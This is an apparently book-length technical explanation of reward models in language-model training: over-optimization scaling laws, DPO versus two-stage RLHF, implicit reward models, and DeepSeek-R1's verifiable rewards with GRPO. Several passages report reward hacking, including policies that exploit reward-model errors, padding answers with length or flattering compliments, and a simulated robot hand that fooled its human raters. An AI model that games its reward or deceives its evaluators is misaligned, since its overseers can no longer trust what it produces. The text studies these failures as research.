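Out of ten answers, the one the proxy scored highest was the right one. Out of 100, the proxy's top answer had a much higher proxy score but a much lower score from the gold model. The table also shows a limit of the experiment, because the gold model scores the pothole above the sponge, and most people would not.

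Single questions are noisy, but averages over many prompts followed smooth curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one. The average gold score was close to

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods, and this β is unrelated to the one in the KL penalty. Roughly, α describes how quickly the true score rises at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimization lowers it.

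For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows slowly with n. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where the slope of the curve is 0. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which means choosing among about 150 answers. By d = 4, the gain has fallen to 0. The formula for reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and then falls more gradually, because log d grows more slowly than d.

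The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less satisfactory near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

### Larger reward models, more data and the KL penalty

Gao and colleagues varied the size of the proxy reward models from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Larger proxies led to higher gold scores and had a smaller β. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with proxy size, so the higher scores came almost entirely from less over-optimization.

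More comparisons helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, while using four times as many new comparisons gave much better results.

In these experiments, a larger policy did not exploit the reward model's mistakes faster than a smaller one. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same divergence, although the larger one improved less because it was better to begin with.

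InstructGPT included a KL penalty to reduce over-optimization, but Gao and colleagues found that the penalty only made the policy stop moving away from the initial policy sooner. At any given KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so stopping PPO early would have worked just as well. They warn that this finding may depend heavily on the training settings.

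Reinforcement learning also needed far more divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement, because many changes to a policy have no effect on the reward. A safe divergence limit for one method is therefore a poor guide to a safe limit for the other.

### Why the true score falls

Random errors alone are enough to make a reward model's high scores too optimistic. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both the true score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. On average, an answer with a proxy score 2 points above the mean then has a true score only 1 point above the mean, because noise accounts for the other point. Under these assumptions, more optimization still improves the true score, but by less than the proxy indicates.

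The true score falls only if something else goes wrong. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimization takes the policy beyond the answers the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that length is good without limit. The policy then keeps lengthening its answers after the extra length has stopped being useful. OpenAI's researchers had seen this in other experiments with InstructGPT's setup.

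New comparisons of the current policy's answers should help, as they did in Pong. If k rounds of labeling and training each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same, the total gold score is

k × (d/k) × ( α − β log(d/k) ) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k

The last term is the benefit of collecting fresh labels. It grows with the logarithm of k, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and it must fail for very large k.

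Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far it is worth optimizing with a given amount of data. In their mathematical model, the achievable gain grows like

√( min( log M, K ) )

where M is the number of comparisons and K the limit on the KL divergence. Finding the best of many random candidates has the same pattern, since the highest of N draws from a bell curve rises only with the square root of log N. The formula suggests letting K grow in step with log M. A smaller limit wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks over-optimization.

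The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score followed the predicted curve closely. A simple logarithm fitted the results for the smallest proxy almost as well, and slightly better when the labels contained random errors, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain. It is less uncertain that additional comparisons bring diminishing returns. In the idealized formula, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

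Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports similar rises and falls for methods such as direct preference optimization, which trains a policy directly on comparisons.

All these experiments measure the gap between a proxy and the source of its labels, but not the gap between those labels and what people want. In an earlier OpenAI experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to place itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball, and the people watching approved. A reward model that predicted their judgments perfectly would have given this behavior a high reward.

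### Low error on the data, poor policy

Testing a reward model carefully before using it can fail to prevent these problems. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a reward model can have a low average error on the data and still produce a policy with high regret, which is the shortfall in true reward compared with the best possible policy.

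Suppose one answer in 10,000 in the test data begins with an elaborate compliment, and the reward model scores these answers 5 points too high but is otherwise perfect. Its average error on the test data is only 5 / 10,000 = 0.0005. A policy trained to maximize the score could learn to begin every answer with such a compliment, and the average error on its answers would then be 5.

For a given data distribution, a sufficiently low error in the reward model guarantees a good policy. But the required error depends on how rare the badly scored answers are, and for any fixed error above 0, the guarantee fails on some realistic data distributions. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems remain when training includes a penalty for moving away from the original policy, as InstructGPT's did.

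### An accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly can train a policy extremely slowly if its scores for the policy's likely answers are nearly equal.

A reward model can rank answers correctly and still produce a small policy gradient if its rewards are close together. If a policy gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, the gradient on the better answer's logit is 0.25 times the difference between their rewards. Rewards of 1 and 0 give a gradient of 0.25, while rewards of 0.51 and 0.49 give 0.005, which is one fiftieth as large. Razin and colleagues proved that the training time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times lower, this minimum time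 is 10 times longer.

They tested the idea on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong reward model as the true reward. They trained their own reward models on comparisons of the policy's answers, comparisons of other models' answers, or a mixture of the two. They also made a version of the true reward with the same rankings but smaller gaps between scores. They put all the rewards on a common scale before measuring the variance.

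| Reward used for training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned from other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

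The compressed version improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a learned reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward. Accuracy mattered more later, when the gains from learned reward models leveled off and sometimes reversed.

After one pass, a reward model's variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in true reward, while its accuracy on other models' answers had a correlation of −0.51. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, one of them deliberately built to be accurate but slow, so the negative correlation may not hold in general.

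High variance also doesn't help if the reward model is inaccurate. Among four publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise accordingly. The best of the four depended on which language model was being trained, because a reward model can separate one language model's typical answers well and another's badly.

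None of this applies to best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the scores. A perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice there, even if its scores are close together.

### Some errors are harmless or even helpful

Razin and other colleagues went on to ask which mistakes matter. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied a simplified policy in which the pressure on each answer's logit is

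π(y) × ( r(y) − average reward )

Either factor can make an error harmless. If a bad answer's score is wrong but still below the policy's average, training makes the answer less likely anyway. An error on an answer that the policy almost never writes has little effect because π(y) is close to 0.

This second kind of harmless error is compatible with the example of the rare compliments because the two results concern different amounts of optimization. Shang and colleagues proved that errors on rare answers have little effect over a limited training time, and the rarer the answer, the longer that time can be. Fluri and colleagues considered policies after optimization, when a rare answer may have become common. Best-of-n with 60,000 samples can also find an answer that a short training run would never encounter.

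Errors in the reward model can help when they keep the policy from getting stuck on a mediocre answer. Suppose the true rewards are 1 for the best answer, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for everything else, and the policy's probabilities for them are 1%, 20% and 79%. The average reward is −0.62. The upward pressure on an answer is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds that average. This is 0.01 × 1.62 ≈ 0.016 for the best answer and 0.2 × 1.42 ≈ 0.28 for the mediocre one, about 18 times as much. The policy soon writes the mediocre answer almost every time. Its average reward is then close to 0.8, and very little pressure toward the best answer remains.

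Suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1. The average falls to −0.98, the pressure on the mediocre answer becomes slightly negative, and training makes only the best answer more likely. Shang and colleagues observed this difference in simulations with the same three rewards. They proved that the delay caused by the correct reward can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. The proof assumes that raising one answer's probability does not directly affect the logits of the others. In a real language model, learning a mediocre answer may also make a similar but better one more likely.

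### Testing the reward model by training a policy

Accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons is still the most common way to evaluate a reward model, since it needs only the reward model and some labeled pairs. Shang and colleagues tried to improve it by ignoring wrong rankings in which every rejected answer scores below the policy's average, since these are probably harmless. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each and checked how well the accuracy scores predicted the improvement in true reward. The adjusted measure usually predicted it better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

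The test prompts also mattered. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark, was a noticeably worse predictor than accuracy on the prompts used to train the policy. A developer who chooses a reward model from a public ranking is therefore relying on prompts and answers that may never come up when the policy is trained.

A better evaluation would measure accuracy and variance on the current policy's own answers and repeat the measurements as the policy changes. Even this could not replace training a policy and asking people to compare the results, as Ouyang and colleagues did, but that is a slow way to test a reward model. The comparison of 13 reward models on four language models, with three runs for each combination, took 156 training runs, and it used another reward model in place of human judges.

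## Summarization experiments compared direct policy training with reward modeling

OpenAI trained InstructGPT in two stages. It first trained a reward model on human comparisons of responses, then used the reward model's scores to train the policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that both methods have the same optimal policy, which makes the separate reward model seem unnecessary. In later experiments on summarizing forum posts, the two-stage method still produced better summaries, and researchers disagree about why.

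### Deriving DPO

DPO starts from the goal of InstructGPT's third stage, which is to maximize the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model:

E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here x is the prompt, y the answer and π_ref the reference model, usually the one that has had only supervised fine-tuning. Writing the KL divergence as an average over the policy's answers and dividing everything by −β turns the goal into minimizing

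E[ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) − r(x, y)/β ]

The InstructGPT case described the policy that solves this problem. As a formula, it is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref exp(r/β) over all possible answers. In terms of π*, the quantity to minimize is the average over prompts of

KL( π ‖ π* ) − log Z(x)

Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is 0 only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*.

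Nobody can compute π* this way for a language model, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The unknown Z is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. The loss for InstructGPT's reward model, −log σ(r_w − r_l), uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so Z cancels. What remains is the DPO loss:

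−log σ( β log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

where y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. The policy is now the only unknown. The term β log(π/π_ref) acts as a reward model without being a separate network, so researchers call it an implicit reward model.

The formula holds in the earlier case of two equally likely answers with rewards of 2 and 1. With β = 1, the best policy gave the better answer a probability of about 73.1%, so the log ratios are log(0.731/0.5) ≈ 0.38 and log(0.269/0.5) ≈ −0.62. They differ by exactly 1, as the rewards do. Adding log Z ≈ 1.62 to each log ratio gives the original rewards.

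### One pair of answers

In practice β is smaller, for example 0.1. If training has made the preferred answer 7.4 times as likely as it was under the reference model and the rejected answer 0.37 times as likely, the log ratios are 2 and −1, and the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1. The reward difference is 0.3, so the policy's implied probability that a person will choose the preferred answer is σ(0.3) ≈ 57%.

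A 20-fold shift in relative probability therefore counts as only a slight preference. To predict 90%, which is odds of 9 to 1, the policy would have to shift the relative probability by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so moderate changes to each token can produce a shift this large. If both answers have 50 tokens, it is enough to make each token of the preferred answer about 25% more likely and each token of the rejected one about 20% less likely.

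Each training step raises the log probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the step is proportional to β times the probability that the policy gives to the wrong ranking. This product is 0.1 × 0.43 = 0.043 in the example, and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for a pair that the policy already ranks correctly with 90% confidence. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

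They also proved that the implicit form does not restrict which preferences a model can learn. Adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to a reward changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. Among rewards that differ only in this way, exactly one has the form β log(π/π_ref), provided the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability.

DPO is much simpler to run than InstructGPT's third stage. It needs no separate reward model, no critic and no new answers during training.

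The first results suggested that this simplicity did not hurt performance. On a task where a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward. The researchers also trained a 6-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's did so 57% of the time. When the same policies summarized news articles, the win rates were 36% and 26%.

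People who directly compared summaries from the two methods chose DPO's 58% of the time. When GPT-4 was the judge, the winner depended on the prompt. DPO won 54% of comparisons when the prompt mentioned conciseness and 47% when it did not.

### Why a reward model should not help

By 2025, however, the evidence favored training a reward model first and then the policy. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) cite comparisons by universities, companies and open-source developers in which this two-stage method did better than direct policy training, and note that developers of the most capable models almost always used it. They found this puzzling for two reasons.

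Direct preference optimization (DPO) and reward modeling followed by reinforcement learning provably have the same optimum if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions. Training a reward model picks the reward from this set that makes the human choices most probable. DPO uses the same loss on the same set, so it picks the same reward. Reinforcement learning then looks for the best policy for that reward, which is the policy DPO already has. The proof holds for any amount of data, but it assumes that every training stage finds the exact optimum.

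The assumption about matching sets is reasonable for language models, because the two networks usually differ only in the last layer.

The other reason comes from information theory. A reward model gets all its information about people's preferences from the comparisons, so it cannot contain more than they do, and it may lose some. Scoring newly written answers adds no information about those preferences, because the scores are the reward model's predictions rather than new human judgments.

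### A comparison with the same data and the same optimizer

Earlier comparisons had often pitted DPO against PPO, so the optimizer differed as well as the route. Swamy and colleagues used DPO for both. They worked with Pythia, a family of openly available language models, in sizes of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and with the Reddit summarization task. The experiment had four steps:

1. Fine-tune a Pythia model on about 117,000 posts with summaries.
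2. For the direct route, train this model with DPO on about 93,000 human comparisons.
3. For the two-stage route, start from the same fine-tuned model, add one layer that outputs a score, and train it as a reward model on the same comparisons.
4. Have the policy write 25 summaries of each post, rank them with the reward model, and train the policy with DPO on the best and worst of each 25.

Both routes therefore end with DPO and differ only in the pairs used for training. The direct route, which researchers call offline, uses the human comparisons. The two-stage route is called online because it uses pairs of the policy's own summaries, ranked by the reward model's scores. This requires generating and scoring about 2.3 million summaries for 93,000 posts.

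GPT-4o judged the results on 600 posts and clearly preferred those from the two-stage route, although both routes took the same number of training steps. When the researchers repeated the comparison with smaller and smaller fractions of the human data, the gap in win rate stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points.

The reward model could improve a policy that had already finished DPO training. Another round of training on pairs ranked by the reward model helped more than a second pass through the human comparisons. This round used no new human judgments, and the reward model had learned from the same comparisons the policy had already seen.

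A policy might win by exploiting biases in GPT-4o's judgments, so Swamy and colleagues also measured the training objective, which combines the fit to the human comparisons with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The further round improved this objective too.

### Explanations that did not account for the gap

Perhaps answers from the current policy are more useful to learn from than older ones. Swamy and colleagues object that it is unclear how this would work, since the labels come from a reward model trained on the older answers. With that reward model and unlimited computing power, one could in principle calculate the best policy without sampling any answers.

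But computing power is limited, and redundant information can make a problem easier to solve. A Sudoku puzzle gets easier as someone fills in more squares, even if the original squares already determined the solution. To test this explanation, the researchers had the policy summarize nearly three times as many posts and the reward model rank the summaries. The win rate barely changed. This is evidence against it, but the original posts may already have supplied as much redundant information as the policy could use.

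Another possible explanation for the gap is that DPO fails to keep the policy close to the reference model. Its loss covers only the answers in the dataset, so it does little to control the probabilities of other answers. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap. But in earlier work, adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO did not fully close it, and some methods with no reference model do well. In their own experiments, both routes used the same form of regularization.

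Reward models might also benefit more from varied data. In Swamy and colleagues' example of a maze, a reward model can learn the goal from a few successful paths ranked above anything else, while a policy needs to learn the right direction in every cell. To test whether this explained the summarization results, they built a narrow dataset in which the fine-tuned model wrote all the summaries and GPT-4o picked the winners. When training started from that fine-tuned model, the two-stage route now only matched DPO. But a further round of training with the reward model still improved the finished DPO policy, which the explanation does not predict.

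The last of these explanations is that reward models generalize better to unfamiliar answers. The researchers found a difference when they compared ordinary reward models, implicit ones from DPO, and implicit ones trained without a reference model. The ordinary models predicted held-out human comparisons best and DPO's implicit ones worst. The order was the same when the researchers used each model to pick the best of many new summaries. Swamy and colleagues did not consider this a full explanation, because it did not show why the ordinary reward model learned more when all the networks had the same starting point and data.

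### Judging may be simpler than writing

They propose that judging summaries well takes a simpler function than writing them well. This is a version of the classical argument for inverse reinforcement learning. For example, Google's table of road rewards was far smaller than a table of routes would have been. For many problems, checking a solution seems much easier than finding one, and computer scientists call this difference a generation-verification gap.

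The classical argument assumes that the reward model is smaller than the policy, but here the two networks are the same size. Swamy and colleagues answer that large neural networks tend to learn simple functions from few examples, even when they can represent complicated ones. If a simple rule explains the human choices, the reward model will probably learn it. The second stage then produces a policy that is optimal for a simple reward. DPO has to search among all policies, including the many that fit the comparisons but are not optimal for any simple reward.

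They proved that DPO would find the same policy as the two-stage route if it could search only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, provided the networks can represent the solutions. But the only known way to impose this restriction is to learn a simple reward first and then optimize a policy for it.

Swamy and colleagues argue that DPO's implicit reward is closer to a table of action values than to a reward rule, so it does not get around the problem. In the corridor, calculating the action values required a plan for the rest of the route, while the reward rule contained no plan. A language model's score for each next token is like an action value, because it depends on how the answer could continue. Turning action values into a policy takes one softmax, so learning them is about as hard as learning the policy itself.

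Varying the size of the reward model gave some evidence that judging summaries is simple. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. Gao and colleagues had found that larger reward models were better, but their smallest had 3 million parameters, while the smallest in these experiments had 1.4 billion.

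In the 2026 version of their paper, Swamy and colleagues say the advantage of the two-stage route is that it needs less data. With enough comparisons, the direct route should catch up, because the data would determine the right policy everywhere. But the gap held steady at 10 to 12 points. The researchers suggest that closing it in summarization would take far more comparisons than the dataset contains. This is plausible, but it leaves the prediction about unlimited data untested.

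### Two tasks where the advantage disappeared

If the explanation is right, the reward model should stop helping when judging a summary is as hard as writing one. Swamy and colleagues created two tasks that meet this condition.

In the first experiment, the policy had to summarize each post in two words. Writing two words takes almost no planning, so knowing the reward of each answer is nearly the same as knowing what to write. GPT-4o supplied the comparisons. A round of training with the reward model improved the DPO policy's win rate by at most about 1 percentage point.

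The second task kept the usual summary length but used a more complicated reward, ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a summary appear, in the same order, in a summary written by a person. To score summaries perfectly, a reward model would have to contain the human summary of every post, and a model with that information could just copy the summary. Training with the reward model did not improve the score. A second pass of ordinary DPO raised it slightly, so the policy had not yet reached the highest possible score.

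Both results match the prediction, but each task changed something besides the relative difficulty of judging and writing. Two-word answers can vary less, so the best and worst of the 25 samples may be nearly the same. A reward model that has never seen the human summary of a post can only guess a generated summary's ROUGE-L score, and training on inaccurate scores would be unlikely to help whether or not the theory behind the prediction is right.

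### Recognizing a correct answer without being able to write one

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examined one part of this explanation by comparing explicit reward models, which have a separate output for the score as InstructGPT's did, with implicit ones. Earlier studies, including the one by Swamy and colleagues, had found that implicit reward models usually rank answers less accurately. A natural explanation is that an implicit model's task is harder, because raising the reward of a correct answer also means making the language model more likely to write it.

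This explanation is flawed because "more likely" can still mean extremely unlikely. Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit reward model can score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one while raising the total probability of correct answers by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With the earlier values of β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, that factor is e³ ≈ 20. If the reference model writes a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the trained model can rank all answers perfectly and still write a correct one only about once in 50 billion attempts.

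They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network that visit each point exactly once. Checking a proposed cycle is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every large network. Each prompt described a network, and the model had to rank a correct cycle above an incorrect one. Both kinds of reward model started from a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model.

| | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward model |
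|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training networks | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on new networks | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Correct cycles generated | Not applicable | 0 |

The implicit model was slightly better at judging than the explicit model, but it could not produce any correct cycles, even for the networks in its training data.

This refutes the claim that implicit reward models judge poorly because they also have to learn to generate, which Swamy and colleagues used to explain why DPO's implicit rewards predicted held-out comparisons less well. It does not refute their main claim, that policies trained with DPO write worse answers because good policies are harder to learn than good rewards. Razin and colleagues say that a generation-verification gap may still explain differences between the policies. The Hamiltonian experiment is a clear example of such a gap, since training on comparisons produced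 a model that was excellent at judging answers but useless at generating them. The experiment did not include a policy trained on the explicit model's scores, so it cannot show whether the two-stage route would have done better.

### Implicit reward models depend more on wording

Razin and colleagues argue instead that implicit reward models are less accurate because they depend more on the exact words in an answer.

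Suppose people prefer the answer "Yes" to "No", and training changes only the last layer of the network. In an implicit reward model, this layer has a separate set of weights for each word. The difference between the log probabilities of "Yes" and "No" depends only on the weights for those two words, so training changes only those weights. The model learns nothing about whether "Sure" is better than "Nope", however similar these words are to "Yes" and "No".

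An explicit reward model scores every answer by applying the same weights to the list of numbers that represents the answer's meaning in the network. If the numbers for "Sure" resemble those for "Yes", raising the score of "Yes" in training also raises the score of "Sure". Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit model stays at 50% accuracy on unseen words, while an explicit one can do well if the network represents meanings suitably. The proof covers only one-word answers and a network whose other layers do not change.

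With longer answers, the implicit model can do worse than chance. Making one word more likely at a given place in a sentence can make its synonym less likely there, which reduces the synonym's reward. In one experiment, researchers trained both kinds of reward model to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. Both kinds ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, explicit models were right every time and implicit ones only about 2% of the time.

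That experiment used four preferred and four rejected answers, so few that a model can easily memorize their wording. A larger experiment used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and public datasets of chat and mathematics answers. The table shows average accuracy at picking the better of two answers.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New examples of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
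| General chat | The same test answers, paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New examples of the same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | A different mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The second and fifth rows support the explanation, because their wording changes while the subject stays the same. In the third row, however, implicit models trained on chat were about 10 points more accurate than explicit models on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues leave the reason for future work. In the last row, both kinds did little better than guessing.

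Explicit models also separated good and bad answers by a wider margin in every row. Razin and other colleagues had shown in the study of reward variance that a wider margin makes reinforcement learning faster.

The researchers ruled out two other differences between the models as causes of the lower accuracy. An implicit reward adds up scores for every token, while an explicit one normally scores only the finished answer. An implicit reward also subtracts the reference model's log probability.

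Razin and colleagues point out that dependence on wording could also explain part of the gap between direct policy training and reward modeling. If DPO learns people's preferences about wording more than their preferences about meaning, its policy should write worse summaries than one trained on an explicit reward model's scores. The ROUGE-L test is also compatible with this explanation, because ROUGE-L scores summaries on exact wording, which puts a method that depends on wording at no disadvantage. An experiment that varied the difficulty of judging while keeping the importance of wording constant would help distinguish the two explanations.

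### How much data each route needs

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, had already compared the data requirements mathematically. They studied a simple case in which the reward is a weighted sum of d_R features and the logarithm of the policy's probabilities is, up to a constant, a weighted sum of d_P features. With n comparisons and perfect optimization, the shortfall from the best achievable policy is roughly

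two-stage route: √( d_R / n )

DPO: d_P / ( βn )

The KL penalty also adds to the shortfall of both routes, by an amount that can grow with β. The two-stage route can use an arbitrarily small β, but in DPO a small β increases the other term in the shortfall. DPO does best with β proportional to √(d_P / n), which makes its shortfall proportional to the same quantity.

The relative amount of data the two methods need then depends only on the number of features. If the reward needs 100 features and the policy needs 10,000, DPO needs about 100 times as many comparisons as reward modeling to reach the same bound. This makes precise the idea that a simple reward is easier to learn than a complicated policy.

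When both methods need the same number of features and β is fixed, the formulas favor the two-stage route for small datasets and DPO for large ones. With 100 features and β = 1, the values for 25 comparisons are 2 for the two-stage route and 4 for DPO. For 10,000 comparisons, they are 0.1 and 0.01. Nika and colleagues note that language models usually have fewer comparisons than features, which would favor the reward model.

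If both methods use the same features, not just the same number of them, and the same β, they solve the same fitting problem and should arrive at the same policy, as in the proof by Swamy and colleagues. In that case, the formulas probably differ more because of how Nika and colleagues derived the bounds than because of a real difference between the methods.

The direct route has a clearer advantage when the reward model cannot represent what people want. Suppose labelers care about humor but none of the reward model's features captures it. If the best available reward is wrong by up to ε on some answers, the two-stage route's bound includes an extra error of 2ε, no matter how many comparisons are collected. In DPO, the corresponding error shrinks as the dataset grows and β falls, because DPO does not fit that reward. This requires a policy flexible enough to represent the right behavior,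 which is a strong assumption when the reward model is not flexible enough to represent what people want.

For tasks with many steps, Nika and colleagues expect the reward to need fewer features than the policy, because success that is simple to describe can require complex behavior. Their proof covers only tasks in which each action has a predictable result, and they call for large experiments to test the theory. Swamy and colleagues likewise predict that the advantage of the two-stage route grows with the amount of planning a task requires. Setlur et al., in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL Is Suboptimal*, report a related pattern in mathematical reasoning with models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. Methods that used a verifier to judge solutions scaled better than those without one, and in their theory the gap widens as the models write longer solutions.

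## Reasoning models are rewarded by checkers and by learned judges

Summaries have no answer key, so researchers who trained models to write them had to learn a reward from people's choices. For many mathematics and programming problems, a short program can score any number of attempts against an answer key. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, relied on such programs to train R1, a reasoning model (a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers). DeepSeek deliberately used no learned reward for reasoning tasks. Researchers have since returned to learned rewards for tasks that no program can check.

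### Two rules and no reward model

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes R1 and a simpler model, R1-Zero. R1-Zero started as a 671-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. It then went through reinforcement learning without first imitating example answers.

Its reward had two equally weighted parts. The accuracy reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. In mathematics, the model had to write its answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a program could check it against the correct one. For programming problems, a program ran the model's code on test cases. The format reward gave credit for putting the reasoning between two markers, separate from the answer. Neither part measured the quality of the reasoning. Researchers call such rewards verifiable rewards.

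The researchers did not use a neural reward model here because they had seen policies exploit the errors of such models during large-scale training, which they call reward hacking. They add that retraining the reward model would have taken a lot of computation and complicated the process. R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million answers, and the checkers graded all of them by the same standard, however much the policy changed.

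Checkers still take work to build. DeepSeek had no test cases for about 7,700 contest problems in R1's training data, so another language model wrote programs to generate the tests. The researchers discarded tests that correct solutions failed and kept those that exposed incorrect solutions.

The need for a checker also limited which problems the models could be trained on. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was hard to determine. A checker that tests only the final answer also rewards a lucky guess as much as a sound argument. The training data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options each, so a random guess would be right 12.5% to 25% of the time.

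### GRPO compares answers to the same question

PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, trains a critic to estimate how much reward to expect. DeepSeek instead used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which gets this estimate from other answers to the same question. The policy writes a group of answers, 16 in R1-Zero's case, and the advantage of an answer with reward r is

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

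Suppose a group of four answers receives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, and every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training raises the probability of every token in the two correct answers and lowers those in the two incorrect ones, with the same clipping as in PPO.

If only the first answer is correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and the others get about −0.58 each, so a rare success counts for more than a common one. If all the answers are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group. This happens often on hard problems. A policy that solves a problem 1% of the time fails 16 attempts in a row about 85% of the time.

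GRPO saves computation by not using a critic, which is usually about as large as the policy. A critic also has to predict the final result from a partial answer, which is difficult when a reasoning model may later correct itself. In a test on mathematics problems with a smaller model, PPO with its usual settings did considerably worse than GRPO, but it came close after careful tuning. GRPO's main advantage is therefore that it needs less computation and tuning.

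InstructGPT's training involved a policy, a critic and a reward model. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek trained only the policy. A KL penalty penalized the policy for diverging from a frozen copy of itself, which the researchers updated every 400 steps.

### R1-Zero's scores in 2025

On AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for high school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. On the hardest of five levels in MATH, a collection of competition problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. The finished R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, about the same as the 79.2% that OpenAI had reported for o1. Newer models have since passed these scores.

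R1-Zero's answers also became much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" appeared more often as the model went back over its work. The rules did not cover length or self-correction. Part of the improvement came after the researchers doubled the maximum answer length, when accuracy and length both jumped.

The base model also contributed a lot. It had been trained on a great deal of worked mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues say this let it produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then pick out the good ones. If the base model had never solved a problem, GRPO would have had no correct solutions to reinforce.

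The method spread quickly. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) quotes an outside researcher who calls the model "quite influential".

### Where R1 still used reward models

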